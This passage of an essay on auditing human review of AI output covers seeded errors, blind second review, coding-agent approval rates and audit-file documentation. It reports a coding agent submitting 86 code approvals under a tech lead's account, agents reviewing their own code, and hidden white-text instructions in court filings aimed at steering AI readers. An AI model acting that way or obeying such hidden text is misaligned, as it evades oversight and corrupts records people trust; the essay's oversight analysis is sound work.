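An outsider can check a correction against the source. In the example with 1,000 summaries, all 16 of the careful reviewer's rejections were justified, while an average of 0.4 of the random reviewer's 20 were. Comparing those 20 summaries with their contracts would be enough to make an inspector very suspicious of the random reviewer.

Corrections are evidence only about the errors a reviewer noticed. Someone who caught two absurd prices and missed the other 18 errors would have made only justified corrections, but found just 10% of the errors. The kind of correction also matters. Restoring a missing refund clause is good evidence that the reviewer read the contract, but they could change "commence" to "begin" after reading only the summary.

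People can correct an AI system often and still miss important problems. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. In sessions with one agent, Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the turns analysed. Yet across the collection, code written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines as code people wrote alone. Users may notice much sooner that a program doesn't do what they asked than that it isn't secure.

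### Blind second review

A firm can look for missed errors by having a second person review the same work without seeing the first person's verdicts. Suppose the careful reviewer caught 16 errors, and a second reviewer catches 15, of which 12 are the same. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The firm can also estimate the total number of errors:

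16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20

This calculation works only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the batch also contains ten errors of a kind neither reviewer knows to look for. The calculation still gives 80%, but the first reviewer has caught only 16 of 30 errors, or 53%.

Reviewing 1,000 summaries twice also takes a lot of work. A random sample of 100 would include only two of the 20 errors on average, and would have about a 12% chance of including none.

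The second reviewer will often find more errors by using a different source. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the documents. A second person who only reread the false transcripts might not have found anything wrong.

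### Seeded errors

Airports test the people who screen bags by showing them false threats, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that isn't there. The screener decides what to do as usual, and a message then reveals that the threat was artificial. Over time, the airport can calculate a detection rate for each screener, which would be very hard to do with real bombs because almost no bags contain one.

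An audit firm could estimate a reviewer's detection rate by placing known errors, called seeded errors, in the work. For example, it could take some summaries that a colleague has already checked, delete a refund clause from each, and mix them in with the others the reviewer receives. If the reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%.

With only 30 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 63% to 90%, so about two to seven of the batch's 20 real errors could remain. If the firm seeded 300 errors and the reviewer caught 240, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%. The firm can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors there were. If the rate is 80% and the reviewer caught 16 real errors, there were probably about 20.

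The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 15 of the 30 seeded errors are invented discounts and 15 are missing clauses, and the reviewer catches all the discounts but only nine of the missing clauses. The overall rate is still 80%. But if 18 of the 20 real errors are missing clauses, the reviewer will catch only about 64% of the real errors and miss about seven, rather than the four expected at an 80% rate.

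Seeding can also change how well people review. Adding 30 errors to a batch with 20 makes errors more than twice as common, and people in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment were much better at finding common items than rare ones. A firm that seeds errors for one week will therefore probably overestimate how many its reviewers catch the rest of the year. If it seeds them all the time, as airports can with false threats, reviewers always work under the conditions in which they are tested.

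The firm also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Someone has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them before anyone uses the summaries. It seems fair to tell reviewers that the firm seeds errors, as long as it doesn't say where they are.

An outside inspector usually arrives after the review is over, too late to plant errors and see whether the reviewers catch them. The inspector can still ask for the results of the firm's own tests, and ask whether the reviewers had the same three minutes per contract in those tests as in their normal work.

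### What people catch when they supervise coding agents

For coding agents, both an approval rate and a detection rate are available. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports 97%.

Even a 97% approval rate isn't necessarily too high. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether users were really checking, someone had to see how they responded to dangerous commands.

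In an Anthropic comparison reported by the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic check stopped 937 (89%). People stopped roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic wasn't a neutral party, since it used the comparison to justify making the automatic check the default for many users, but the gap is very large.

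Reviewers' own accounts can make their reviews seem more careful than they were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to do this, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use.

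Users seem to be more critical when they have something meaningful to read. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A single command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the request for approval showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had approved actions automatically.

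An outsider should check what the reviewer had on the screen before blaming them for missing something, because the reviewer and the AI may not have seen the same document. Hopkins describes a litigant who hid white text on a white background in court filings, mostly to instruct any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide on the filings. But an auditor who compared an AI summary of such a document with the visible page would not see the instructions that had influenced the summary.

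### Written reasons and the audit file

Inspectors depend on the audit file. Under ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and what it concluded on significant matters. The team can clarify the file in conversation, but a spoken explanation isn't enough by itself.

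That auditor would learn little from a note next to contract 27 that reads "reviewed, no exceptions." A more useful note would read, "Compared with the signed contract. Clause 14 allows returns for a year. Missing from the summary, now added." Anyone with the contract can check this by reading clause 14. The note also contains a fact that the reviewer couldn't have copied from the original summary, which makes it much better evidence that they read the contract.

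The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains how to document AI tools. If a team uses one to carry out audit procedures, the guidance suggests recording these things in the file where appropriate:

- what the tool does and why the team used it
- the version of the tool and the model
- the data and prompts that the team entered, and any changes to the settings
- why the tool was suitable for this audit, and how the team made sure the data were complete and accurate
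- evidence that the firm had approved the tool
- how the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work

The firm can keep some of this centrally. For example, a team may not need to note the version if the audit software allows only the latest approved one. The guidance came out on 26 June 2025, and the FRC (2025) says it is not prescriptive and adds no new requirements.

Most of the list concerns the tool, but the last item can reveal something about the reviewer. The guidance describes an imaginary team whose AI tool flags unusual journals, which are entries in a company's accounting records. Some of the flagged journals have values that are uncommon for their description. The team finds that these values are correct, so it suspects that the unflagged journals with the same description may be the odd ones. It investigates those too and finds that somebody recorded the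 description incorrectly, though the transactions are genuine. The team documents why it reached this conclusion, so a reader of the file could see that it went beyond the tool's list because of something it had found.

The guidance lets a team that runs a tool several times use its judgment about whether to document every run or only the last. Documenting only the last keeps files short, but a team could rerun the tool until it produced a convenient answer, and the file might look as if the team had run it only once. Recording the number of runs and the reason for each would take little space.

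### Reasons that an AI wrote

A reviewer can also ask an AI to write the reasons. Suppose a firm requires two sentences justifying every approval, and the auditor gets them from the tool that summarised contract 27. The tool might write that the summary accurately covers the payment and delivery terms. That sounds specific and may be true, but both the summary and the reason for approving it omit the refund clause.

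The FRC's guidance doesn't necessarily require the audit file to mention a tool that drafted working papers, unless an experienced auditor would need to know about it to understand the basis for the audit report or a significant matter. That is sensible for a tool that tidies the wording. But if the AI supplied the reasons, they are little evidence of the auditor's thinking, and a later reader ought to know that the AI supplied them.

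In software, AI systems already do a good deal of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

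Even the reviewer's name may be misleading. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at a startup called Bashi AI. During a period when changes to the company's code needed a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave his engineers' work. Of the 263 changes in that period, 71 had no other approval. The records attributed all 86 approvals to Manji, who hadn't noted which ones he had decided himself. Giving the agent its own account would at least have shown who submitted each approval.

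AI help with the wording does little harm if the reviewer's findings come first. An auditor could mark clause 14, write "returns missing" and let an AI turn this into a sentence. The firm should keep the original mark and note, because they are better evidence of the review than the AI's sentence. The firm could also pick a few approvals at random and ask the auditor about them the next day. Someone who compared contract 27 with its summary might well forget the details, but should be able to find the returns clause and explain why it affects the sales figure.

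### Which version the reviewer approved

A good review is useless if someone then uses the uncorrected version. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. If his account is right, he caught the errors, but the court received the uncorrected draft anyway.

Hopkins wants organisations to tie each approval to a specific version, so that later changes are visible. They could do this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing one comma in the summary of contract 27 would produce a different hash. If the firm stores the hash with the approval, anyone can recalculate it later to check whether the summary in use is the one the auditor approved, though a match is no evidence that the auditor read it.

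The approval should also identify the version of the contract. A summary that was accurate in March may be wrong after the customer negotiates a right of return in June. Similarly, if a coding agent can rewrite a script after the user has read it, approving the command that runs the script doesn't determine what the computer will do.
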